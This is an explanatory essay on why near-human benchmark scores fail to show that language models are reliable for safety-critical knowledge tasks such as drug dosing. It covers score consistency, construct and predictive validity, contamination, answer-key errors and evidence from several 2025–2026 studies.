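# Why near-human benchmark scores do not show that a language model is reliable in safety-critical knowledge tasks

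## What a benchmark score is and what reliability would require

A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes replies to questions people type in. People now ask these programs things they used to ask a pharmacist, a safety officer or a reference book. Developers and outside evaluators compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. On many benchmarks of medical, scientific and technical knowledge, the leading models of 2026 score about as well as the people who took the same test, or better. Developers and buyers often cite those scores as a reason to trust a model's answers. People disagree about how good a reason they are, partly because "reliable" has at least three meanings.

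### How a benchmark works

A benchmark item is a single question or problem with a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers wrote or collected and treat as correct. The scoring rule compares the model's answer with the reference answer. For multiple-choice items, a program checks whether the two letters match. For free-text answers, a human grader or a second language model decides whether the answer is close enough. Each item yields a mark, usually 1 or 0, and the benchmark score is the average mark. A model that earns 920 marks on 1,000 items scores 92%.

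This calculation weights every item equally, so a harmless error lowers the score as much as a deadly one. Many scoring rules also give 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention (declining to answer or flagging uncertainty instead of guessing), so a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

A percentage score is hard to interpret alone, because 60% may be poor on one test and excellent on another. Evaluators therefore often add a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using such baselines to help interpret scores and adds that they should be statistically robust. A "near-human" score is close to the score of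 a particular group of people, who worked with or without reference books and had a certain amount of time per question.

### Safety-critical knowledge tasks

A safety-critical knowledge task involves finding, extracting or stating facts that someone will act on, where a wrong fact can cause serious harm.

- A nurse wants the paracetamol dose for a small child. The treatment guideline gives an amount per kilogram of body weight for each dose, and a separate maximum for the whole day. If a model returns the daily maximum as a single dose, the child gets several times too much.
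- A technician is about to spend a shift near a solvent and wants the exposure limit from its chemical safety sheet. The sheet has a table with an eight-hour average limit and a higher limit for short exposures of about fifteen minutes. If a model returns the short-exposure figure, the technician may breathe too much solvent all day.

The technician's question is also a small case of multi-modal knowledge extraction, which means turning text, tables, charts and images in documents into structured facts. In both examples the answer is one number, and the person who needs it is in a poor position to notice if it is wrong. An error that causes serious harm is a severe failure, however rare it is.

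### Three meanings of "reliable"

In educational testing, a reliable test gives the same test taker about the same score on a second sitting or on an equivalent set of questions. This property, more clearly called score consistency, has a narrow and a broad form, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because the benchmark questions are only a sample of that universe, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but be indistinguishable in generalized accuracy. Score consistency is useful, but consistent scores can still be wrong, like the readings of a bathroom scale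 that always shows five kilos too little.

People also call a model reliable when its answers are consistent, meaning that it gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. Consistency is a property of individual answers rather than of the total score. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so consistency can't be taken for granted. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission by Princeton University researchers, explains why consistency matters. Of two models with identical accuracy, one may fail on a fixed group of tasks, which users can learn to handle some other way, while the other fails on different tasks at each attempt.

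A model can be consistent without being correct. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency by running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that returned the same wrong dose every time would therefore score 1 on that task.

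Engineers, by contrast, call a system reliable if it does what its users require, without failure, for a stated period under stated conditions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies this approach to language models. The approach requires an operational profile, which lists the requests that will occur in use and how often each occurs, as well as a definition of failure and a procedure for deciding whether one has happened. If P(x) is the share of requests of type x, and F(x) is 1 when the system fails on x and 0 when it does not, then in the simplest case the probability of failure on the next request is the sum, over all x, of P(x) × F(x).

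A benchmark's error rate is the same sum with every P(x) set to 1/n, so all items count equally, whereas the failure rate in use weights each request by how often people make it. The two rates are equal only if the test has the same mix of cases as real use and its marking rule counts as errors what users would count as failures. Two hospitals can also use the same model and have different failure rates.

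How low the error rate must be depends on the job. A model that is right 92% of the time, with independent errors, answers ten questions without a mistake only about 43% of the time (0.92^10). That might be acceptable for a pharmacist who checks every answer. The Princeton researchers argue that a 90% success rate may suit a system that assists a person but be inadequate for one that acts alone.

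Researchers differ on whether reliability includes the severity of errors. Zhao treats safety, meaning freedom from intolerable harm, as a separate property, since frequent harmless errors make a system unreliable but not dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues include bounded severity among their four dimensions of reliability, but leave it out of the overall average because averaging would hide catastrophic failures in a system that behaves well 99% of the time. When people act on a model's answers, both the frequency and the severity of its errors matter. In the dispute over benchmarks, a model is reliable if its failures are rare enough and mild enough for a stated use.

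### Construct validity and predictive validity

A test can give consistent scores without measuring the right thing. Psychologists and educators use the term "construct" for the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as "clinical knowledge". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its intended construct. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education names two ways a test can fall short. It may miss important parts of the construct, as a pharmacology exam without any questions about children would, or something extraneous may affect the scores. For language models, a commonly suspected extraneous factor is the shortcut, a cue that yields the right answer on a test without the ability being tested.

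Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as how many wrong doses reach patients. A driving theory exam could be an excellent measure of how well people know the road rules and still predict crashes poorly.

Both kinds of validity depend on the claim that a test score is used to support. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, give the example of a model that solves mathematics olympiad problems. Its score on those problems is decent evidence that it can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, but weak evidence that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert, because the second claim goes much further beyond what the evaluators measured.

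### Six premises between the score and the conclusion

Someone who concludes that a model is reliable because it scores near human level leaves most of the reasoning unstated. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) express the general pattern in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* as a formula in which measurement and assumptions together imply the inference. For safety-critical knowledge tasks, the inference requires six assumptions.

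1. The reference answers are right.
2. The items were unseen. That is, there was no contamination, the presence of test items or close equivalents in the model's training data.
3. The items measure the intended ability.
4. The test resembles the use. That is, there is no large distribution shift, a difference between the mix of cases in the test and the mix of cases in use.
5. The average is informative enough about the worst errors.
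6. The human comparison is apt.

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) gives versions of the second and third as the two conditions a strong benchmark result must meet to indicate broader ability. The others matter more when more depends on a single answer.

A hypothetical case shows how little we can infer about reliability from a benchmark score. A hospital is considering a model for looking up doses on its wards. The evidence is a benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about doses. The model answers 920 correctly (92%), and a panel of pharmacists averaged 93%. Both scores stay the same throughout the example.

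Start with the answer key. Suppose the makers copied it from an edition of the guideline that has since changed, and 40 of the doses in it are out of date. The model learned the old doses from old documents and collects 40 marks for them. By the current guideline it has 880 right. (A bad key can also work against a model, by marking correct answers wrong.)

Now suppose the key is perfect, but 300 of the questions had been on a revision website whose text was in the model's training data. The model answers all 300 correctly from memory and gets 620 of the other 700 right, so its total is still 920. Its accuracy on the 700 questions it had not seen in training is about 89%, which means its error rate on new questions is more than 11%, not the 8% implied by the overall score.

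Even if all the questions were new, the correct option might usually be the longest because the question writers took more care over it. A model that has learned this pattern can score higher by favouring longer options. A nurse on the ward types a question with no answer options, and without them the model might have got only 700 right.

The mix of cases can mislead even when each question is sound. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions concern children and the other 950 concern adults, and the model correctly answers 30 of the questions about children and 890 of those about adults. On a children's ward where four in five questions concern children, its expected accuracy is 0.8 × 60% plus 0.2 × 93.7%, or about 67%.

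Now suppose the test has the same mix of questions as the wards. Its 80 wrong answers could all be slightly low doses that would do little damage, or 75 could be slightly low and five ten times too high. The score is the same in both cases, but in the second, if the wards ask 200 questions a day, the model would recommend about one tenfold overdose a day. A tenfold error that occurred once in 10,000 questions would probably not show up in the test at all. Even AI safety benchmarks rarely distinguish levels of severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found only 36 that do.

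Finally, suppose the pharmacists took the test without books, at a minute per question, whereas at work they have the guideline open, a colleague checks the order, and their error rate is half a percent. The model's 8% error rate is then near-human only when compared with pharmacists working in a way that no hospital would allow.

In each variation, one premise fails and the argument fails with it. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the educational measurement theorist Michael Kane, compare the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span may bring down the whole inference. Supporting each premise separately may not be enough either. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) points out that the evidence for different steps often comes from studies of different systems and populations, so the results can each be sound without jointly supporting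 the conclusion. For example, if one study shows that a bare model answers unseen questions correctly, and another shows that nurses catch most errors in a different product, the two studies together do not show that either system is reliable.

### Four views

Everyone agrees that a premise can fail, but people disagree about how often the premises fail, which failures matter most, and what evidence could make up for them. There are four views on this, and a person can hold more than one.

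- High scores are good evidence of trustworthiness. A model could hardly do well on many different tests without the underlying knowledge, and societies already license doctors and engineers partly on the strength of examinations.
- Benchmarks often do not measure what they claim, because of faulty keys, contamination, shortcuts and questions that cover too little of the ability named on the label.
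- No affordable test can rule out rare, severe failures, even if every item in it is flawless.
- Reliability has to be shown in use, because it belongs to a model together with its users, its documents and the checks around it, and a test of the model alone leaves most of that out.

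## The view that high scores are good evidence of trustworthiness

The best argument for trusting high scores is that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, including ones that different people wrote, in different formats, about different subjects. Broad knowledge and skill could explain this pattern more easily than flaws peculiar to one test, such as a leaked answer key or a tendency for the correct option to be the longest. Someone asking about a dose or an exposure limit hopes the model has that knowledge and skill.

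### A general factor in benchmark scores

Psychologists noticed more than a century ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a single number per person, called the general factor, captures much of the variation in scores. Language models show a similar pattern, and it is strong enough to predict their scores on tests that nobody has run.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects published results into a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells (23.3%) contain a score. The paper's method for filling in the rest is called BenchPress.

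1. Convert each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out the scores that bunch together near 0 and 100.
2. Put all the benchmarks on a common scale.
3. Fit the formula below to the known scores, use it to predict the missing ones, and convert the predictions back to percentages.

predicted score of model m on benchmark b = overall average + a(m) + c(b) + u₁(m) × v₁(b) + u₂(m) × v₂(b)

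Here a(m) is the amount by which model m tends to beat the average, and c(b) is the corresponding figure for benchmark b. The last two terms correct for models that are unusually good or bad at particular kinds of test. Two such terms were enough, and in a separate check, predictions got worse with more than two factors.

To test the method, they hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from everything else. The median error was 4.6 percentage points. For 35 of the 49 benchmarks they assessed individually, the median error was below 15% of the true score. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed table ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. The method also predicted the remaining scores of 27 new models with a typical error of 4.8 points, using only five known scores for each and data from models released earlier. On a larger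 table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

Some benchmarks relevant to safety-critical knowledge tasks are harder to predict from other benchmarks. For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos also identified the other benchmark whose scores track it best. The median correlation within these pairs was 0.97. The five benchmarks with the weakest correlations included a suite of safety tests (0.62), the health benchmark HealthBench (0.79 in absolute value) and OmniDocBench (0.82), which tests whether a model can convert document pages into structured text. This evidence is tentative because some pairs of benchmarks have only a handful of models in common, but it suggests that the general factor is a poorer guide to health advice and document reading than to, say, competition mathematics.

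### Tests compared with impressions from use

The usual alternative to benchmarks is the opinion of people who have used the models. These users ask different questions, remember the striking answers, and often never learn which of the others were wrong. A benchmark tests every model on the same questions under the same conditions, and an evaluator can repeat it when the next version comes out. It is also fairly cheap. A full set of evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, but a clinical trial costs far more.

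*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, illustrates what this kind of evidence can show. It used three tests to compare three general models that were current in February 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for clinicians that also use language models.

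- **MedQA.** The researchers drew 500 questions at random from this public set, which imitates the US medical licensing examination.
- **HealthBench.** They drew 500 items from this public set of health conversations, which OpenAI developed. The three general models acted as judges and decided each mark by majority vote.
- **Real clinical queries.** They took 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, had typed into its internal GPT service during their work. Twelve US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer.

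The scores on the two public tests below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The researchers included Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, only in the third test.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real clinical queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
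| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overviews | – | – | 3.27 |

UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the clinicians' questions, compared with 6% for Google's summaries and 1% to 3% for the other systems. Declining is sometimes the right response, so whether the higher rate counts against UpToDate depends on the questions. The physicians flagged harmful content and invented facts at rates that did not differ significantly between systems, but 100 questions would be unlikely to reveal a modest difference in such rare problems.

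The first version of the study contained only the two public tests, and the journal's referees objected. One said that the researchers had not checked for contamination or included any unseen questions. Another thought it very likely that the test items were in the models' training data, and added that such comparisons partly measure how new a model is. The researchers then added the clinicians' questions, which had never been public, and noted that the general models still scored higher. The first referee had also complained that an OpenAI model was grading an OpenAI benchmark on which another OpenAI model did well. The researchers brought in judges from three companies, and later agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as their primary evidence.

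This is a good defence of the ranking but a much weaker one of the scores themselves. Memorised test items could not have helped on the private questions, yet the five systems that took every test finished in the same order there as on MedQA. But the physicians' ratings, from 1 to 4, cannot show how much of Gemini's 97.4% came from memory. The gaps between systems on MedQA also did not match the gaps in the ratings. Claude and OpenEvidence were only three questions apart on MedQA (451 and 448 correct out of 500) but clearly apart in the ratings, while GPT and Claude were 20 questions apart on MedQA and received almost identical ratings.

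The physicians, too, agreed more on how the systems compared than on how to score individual answers. All twelve rated the general models above the clinical tools. On individual answers, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, although most disagreements were by a single point. The physicians also found serious faults in the highly rated models. In optional notes on low-scoring answers, they mentioned missing safety-critical information 33 times. Twelve of those notes were about OpenEvidence, but four each were about GPT and Claude, and two were about Gemini, which had the highest rating.

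Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the study, alleging that the researchers had asked for access to its system to help build a competing product, had been turned down, and had not disclosed this. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, said that they stood by the results and had disclosed the relevant interests. A later preprint found OpenEvidence ahead of the general models, but the company had helped develop and carry out the data collection and had paid the physicians who rated the answers. The dispute counts against the idea that benchmarks settle such questions. Still, the blinded ratings seem more informative than personal impressions. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, told Spichak that OpenEvidence gave better answers than the general models, partly because its layout suited clinicians, but the blinded physicians gave it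 the lowest clarity rating of all six systems.

Other comparisons of general and specialist models are mixed. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (2026), most medical models did no better than several general ones, though one, MedGemma-27B, frequently came second. The researchers warned against concluding that medical training is useless, because the models also differed in age, scale and overall ability. An older study, *Battle of the Bots* (2025), tested 15 systems on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot came top, just ahead of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On some questions nearly every system was wrong, and a ranking cannot reveal an error that all the systems share. Most models, for example, missed smoking as a risk factor for infection after a fracture and chose better-known conditions such as diabetes.

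### Whether one score predicts another

The ranking on MedQA carried over to the clinicians' questions, but five systems are a small sample. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) examined a larger sample from a leaderboard on which one firm, Artificial Analysis, tests every model under the same conditions. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks studied, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation.

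Four of the twelve were "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that take many steps with software tools. Zhu predicted the scores on each of these four from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation between models, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. This supports the view that scores carry over from one kind of task to another, since work-like tasks look rather different from exam questions.

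This evidence has two weaknesses. First, release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the general factor. Newer models do know more, but their developers have also had longer to prepare them for popular tests, and the correlation cannot separate these explanations. Second, the predictions were only of scores on other benchmarks from the same leaderboard, so, as Zhu acknowledges, they do not show whether the scores predict how well a model does real professional work.

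A model's score on one test can also fail to predict its score on another that seems to need the same ability. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on four well-known common-sense benchmarks, which cover everyday events, social situations and physical objects. They then tested the same models on eight other tasks that should draw on common sense, such as working out what someone with a false belief will do, or recognising an indirect request. If the benchmarks measured a general ability, a model's rank on them should have resembled its rank on the other tasks.

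Benchmark scores were good predictors of performance on two of the tests, one of false beliefs and one of physical plausibility called TRIP, and they helped to predict results for model families left out of the analysis. Their relationship with the remaining tests was inconsistent, and some of the correlations with a test of implied meaning were negative. A model's rank differed by an average of six places between a benchmark and one of the tests. Two unrelated rankings of 23 models would differ by about 7.7 places on average, so six is not much better than chance. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a test typically had at most about one model in common.

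Gevers and Daelemans also tried revised versions of the benchmarks, with faulty items removed or questions reworded. Scores on the revised versions did not predict results on the other tests any better. Cleaning up a test may well be worthwhile, but it does not guarantee that its scores are better evidence of anything outside the test.

These results support only limited conclusions. The study used open models from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, well behind the leading systems of 2026, and some of its eight tests were tiny (one had 31 items). It also had too few models to separate common sense from general ability with any confidence. Still, the results fit poorly with the much more consistent pattern on leaderboards. One possible reason is that leaderboards mix very weak models with very strong ones, which makes almost any two tests correlate. Another is that some of the strongest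 correlations rest on very few models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give the example of a benchmark of professional tasks and one of web searching, which correlate at 0.99. Only five models, all leading ones, had scores on both, and the strongest overall tended to score highest on each.

### Why a ranking does not give a failure rate

Even if the general-factor argument were right and better scores always went with fewer errors in use, a hospital could not work out a model's error rate from its score. A hypothetical example involves three models, A, B and C, and two hospitals that each accept at most one wrong dose in 200 questions, or 0.5%.

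| Model | Benchmark score | Error rate at the first hospital | Error rate at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 9% | 0.45% |
| B | 94% | 6% | 0.30% |
| C | 98% | 3% | 0.15% |

At both hospitals the correlation between score and error rate is −1, the strongest possible, so the benchmark correctly identifies the best model. Yet at the first hospital even the best model makes six times the acceptable number of errors. If the linear trend continued, a model with a perfect score would still be wrong 1.5% of the time. At the second hospital, where the questions might be simpler, all three models are good enough. The models have the same scores at both hospitals, and the correlation is also the same because multiplying every error rate by the same number doesn't change it.

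Someone therefore has to measure errors in use for at least a few models before anyone can estimate error rates from scores. Benchmarks then become much more useful. The first hospital could estimate that a new model scoring 96% would be wrong about 4.5% of the time, if the new model followed the same pattern as the old ones. None of the studies above establishes how scores relate to errors in use.

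Prediction errors that hardly affect a ranking can make a large difference to a failure rate. If BenchPress predicted a score of 95% and the true score was 4.6 points lower, the model's error rate would be 9.6% instead of 5%, almost double. Predictions near the top of the scale may well be closer than that. The 15% threshold allows an even larger error, about 14 points on a score of 95%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also calculated intervals that should contain the true score nine times out of ten, which were about 27 points wide. They recommend using their predictions to decide which tests to run, and note that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails.

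### The licensing analogy

Societies let people prescribe drugs and design bridges partly because those people passed examinations. Proponents of this view argue that if a 500-question test is good enough for a doctor, it should be good enough for a model. The comparison is very close for MedQA, whose questions imitate those that American doctors have to answer in their examinations.

In some ways, benchmarks test a model better than licensing exams test a doctor. A candidate takes a licensing exam once or a few times, while an evaluator can ask a model tens of thousands of questions in dozens of subjects and repeat them after every update. One doctor's result is also little evidence of how another will perform, whereas copies of a model are identical, so testing one tests them all as long as the settings and available documents stay the same. But the copies also share mistakes. A doctor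 who misremembers a dose endangers their own patients, while a model with the same error may repeat it in every hospital that uses it.

The analogy is flawed because no profession relies on the examination alone. To get a full licence in the United States, a doctor must normally earn a medical degree, pass the examinations and complete at least a year of supervised hospital training. An engineer usually needs about four years of work experience. During that time, senior colleagues see how the trainee handles incomplete notes, tiredness and questions outside the textbook, and they can step in before a mistake does harm. The examination adds a check on knowledge to what supervisors have already seen, and its pass mark is not meant to estimate how many patients a doctor will harm.

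Examiners also rely on facts about people that may not hold for models. Someone who can explain a rare drug interaction can almost certainly read a number from the correct column of a table, so a medical examination need not test that skill. An evaluator would have to check whether a model has it. Scores on OmniDocBench, which tests document reading, correlate relatively weakly with scores on other benchmarks. This is slight evidence that a model's other abilities may predict its document reading less reliably than a trained person's do.

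A defender of benchmarks could reply that models have practical experience of a sort, since clinicians already ask them questions every day. That experience resembles a residency only if somebody checks the answers and records the errors. A hospital could have its pharmacists look up each dose independently for a few months before anyone acted on the model's answers. Most of the evidence for trusting the model would then come from those months of checking, and the hospital would use the benchmark score mainly to decide which model to try first.

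## The view that benchmarks often do not measure what they claim

Even a hospital that uses a benchmark only to choose which model to try first is assuming that the test measures what its name suggests. Measurement critics think that few benchmark makers have done enough to justify that assumption, and that nobody can tell what a score means without first studying the test. A score on a "clinical reasoning" benchmark may also depend on how well a model follows formatting instructions, how much general knowledge it has, or how many mistakes are in the answer key. This criticism doesn't depend on models being weak, and some of the best evidence for it concerns scores that were too low.

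### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how benchmark makers justify their tests. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, held between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and reported how language models did on it.

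For each paper, an expert filled in a questionnaire about what the benchmark's makers wanted to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims they based on the results. The team reviewed a random sample of 46 papers twice. Agreement between the two reviews averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

- About 22% of the papers did not define the concept. Of the definitions in the other papers, 47.8% were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be.
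- Between 27% and 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions are easy to get. (The review words this figure in two ways.) For 12.3% it was the only method.
- Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity.

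Convenience sampling can distort a score even when every question is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how the model handles larger numbers. A dosing test copied from exam papers could have a similar fault if examiners prefer round body weights.

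The review ends with eight recommendations for benchmark makers.

1. Define the concept, and state what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure that concept and nothing else, for example by checking whether a strict answer format lowers scores.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. If the questions come from an older dataset, explain its limitations.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some questions private.
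6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail because they lack the ability or for some unrelated reason.
8. Justify the claim that the test measures the concept.

These percentages describe what researchers wrote in their papers and don't measure how inaccurate any score is. A paper can omit a definition and still contain a good test. Bean and colleagues apply their own checklist to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for that subject, despite signs of contamination and the lack of an error analysis. They are more doubtful that its scores measure logical reasoning. The review also excludes tests that companies released without peer review and tests in specialist journals, so its sample may not be typical of medical benchmarks.

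### Convergent and discriminant validity

Another way to investigate a benchmark is to compare its results with those of other tests. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same concept, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different concepts. For example, a new anxiety questionnaire should rank people much as older anxiety measures do, but not much as a vocabulary test does. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out a way to check both kinds of validity. They also looked for agreement caused by the testing method, since two questionnaires may agree partly because both are questionnaires.

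*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Seventeen of the benchmarks tested capabilities (knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarisation), and 39 concerned safety, including bias, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by concept, ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the top model from the middling ones and four with formatting problems, which left 48.

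Scores on tests of the same capability generally agreed with one another, but they agreed about as well with scores on tests of other capabilities. Summarisation was the only exception. Desai and colleagues also tried to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, using either one ability score per model for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each benchmark. They measured the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 on average for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests, so the reasoning and knowledge tests seem to measure much the same thing.

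Model rankings agreed much less across the safety tests. Rankings on two tests of bias, or two tests of refusal, often had a correlation near or below zero. The tests may not be at fault, because a word like "bias" can cover several unrelated behaviours. However, tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones ranked the models in strongly opposed orders, as the tests' makers intended.

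At least one popular benchmark, BBQ, may measure reasoning more than the social bias it is meant to test. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, by 0.15 on average. Developers often report BBQ as their only bias benchmark, so a company could announce progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

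The scoring method also mattered. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers grouped the tests only by whether a language model marked them, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

These findings are consistent with the general factor, the main evidence for trusting high scores. But if nearly all capability tests rank models in the same order, a benchmark's "medical knowledge" label adds little information. A hospital would learn that a model is generally capable, but not whether it is unusually weak on children's doses. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability in their correlations, so models could still differ in narrower ways.

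### Separating ability from size

Some of that general ability may be a matter of model size, which is the number of parameters, the adjustable values set in training. Larger models tend to score higher on almost everything, so a statistical method that searches for one shared ability could end up measuring size. Kearns (2025) tries to separate ability from size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford. He applies a method with two equations to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of multiple-choice question, from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm.

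ability k of model m = w(k) × log(size of m) + remainder(k, m)

adjusted score of m on task b = sum over k of loading(b, k) × ability k of m + error(b, m)

The first equation splits each ability into a part that the model's size predicts and a remainder specific to that model. In the second, each task draws on several abilities to different degrees, and the error term accounts for faults in the test. The adjusted score corrects for lucky guesses and for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of the scale.

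In an ordinary factor model, without the size term or the adjustment, one factor explained 72% of the shared variation between tasks. In Kearns's model, which includes both, the largest factor explained 41% and the next two explained 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the apparent general ability is best explained as a proxy for size. But the largest factor also explained 41% in another version in the thesis, which used adjusted scores and no size term, so the drop seems to come from the adjustment, not from separating out size.

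A simpler calculation in the thesis is more persuasive. When Kearns subtracted the score that model size alone would predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tests, but much of it remains. Kearns's model also predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than an earlier method, though the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The approach is hard to apply to the leading commercial models because their developers usually keep the sizes secret.

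### Mistakes in the answer key

A benchmark that tests the right ability will still mislead if its reference answers are wrong. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions about doses and the answer key is wrong on 30 of them (3%). A perfect model disagrees with the key on those 30 and scores 97%. A second model repeats all 30 of the key's mistakes, perhaps because it learned from the same faulty source, and also answers 30 of the other questions incorrectly. It also scores 97%, although 60 of its answers (6%) are wrong.

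More generally, if a model makes e errors on the correctly keyed questions and agrees with a of the mistakes in the key, it earns this many marks:

970 − e + a

Any model for which e equals a scores 97%, so that score is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0% to 6%. The higher rates require the model to match the key's mistakes, which an accurate model would rarely do by chance, but models do sometimes match them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that one reward model, a type of model that scores other models' answers during training, agreed with 78% of the labelling mistakes the audit detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Contamination is one possible explanation.

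*TamilEOT* (2026), a speech dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, is a real case with almost the same numbers. It estimates that 97.1% of its labels are right, so a score much above that would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors. Its best model scored only 86.13%, so the bad labels were not yet the main obstacle, but they become one as systems improve. In tests of choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) found that label errors determine how systems rank once they score above 90%.

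Developers often retire a benchmark when scores reach 90% to 95% because they assume that most of the remaining errors come from flaws in the benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this assumption for fifteen older benchmarks of fairly simple tasks. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected each question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, such as a problem that began with ten cattle stalls and later had twenty. The table gives the average number of errors per model on four of the tests.

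| Test | Errors before cleaning | Errors after cleaning | Share of errors due to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

The assumption was mostly right for SVAMP and SQuAD2.0 and badly wrong for Winograd. One Winograd question describes somebody stirring coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. The model with the lowest overall error rate, OpenAI's o1 at high effort, made 13 errors on the 2,752 cleaned text questions, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o made 66.

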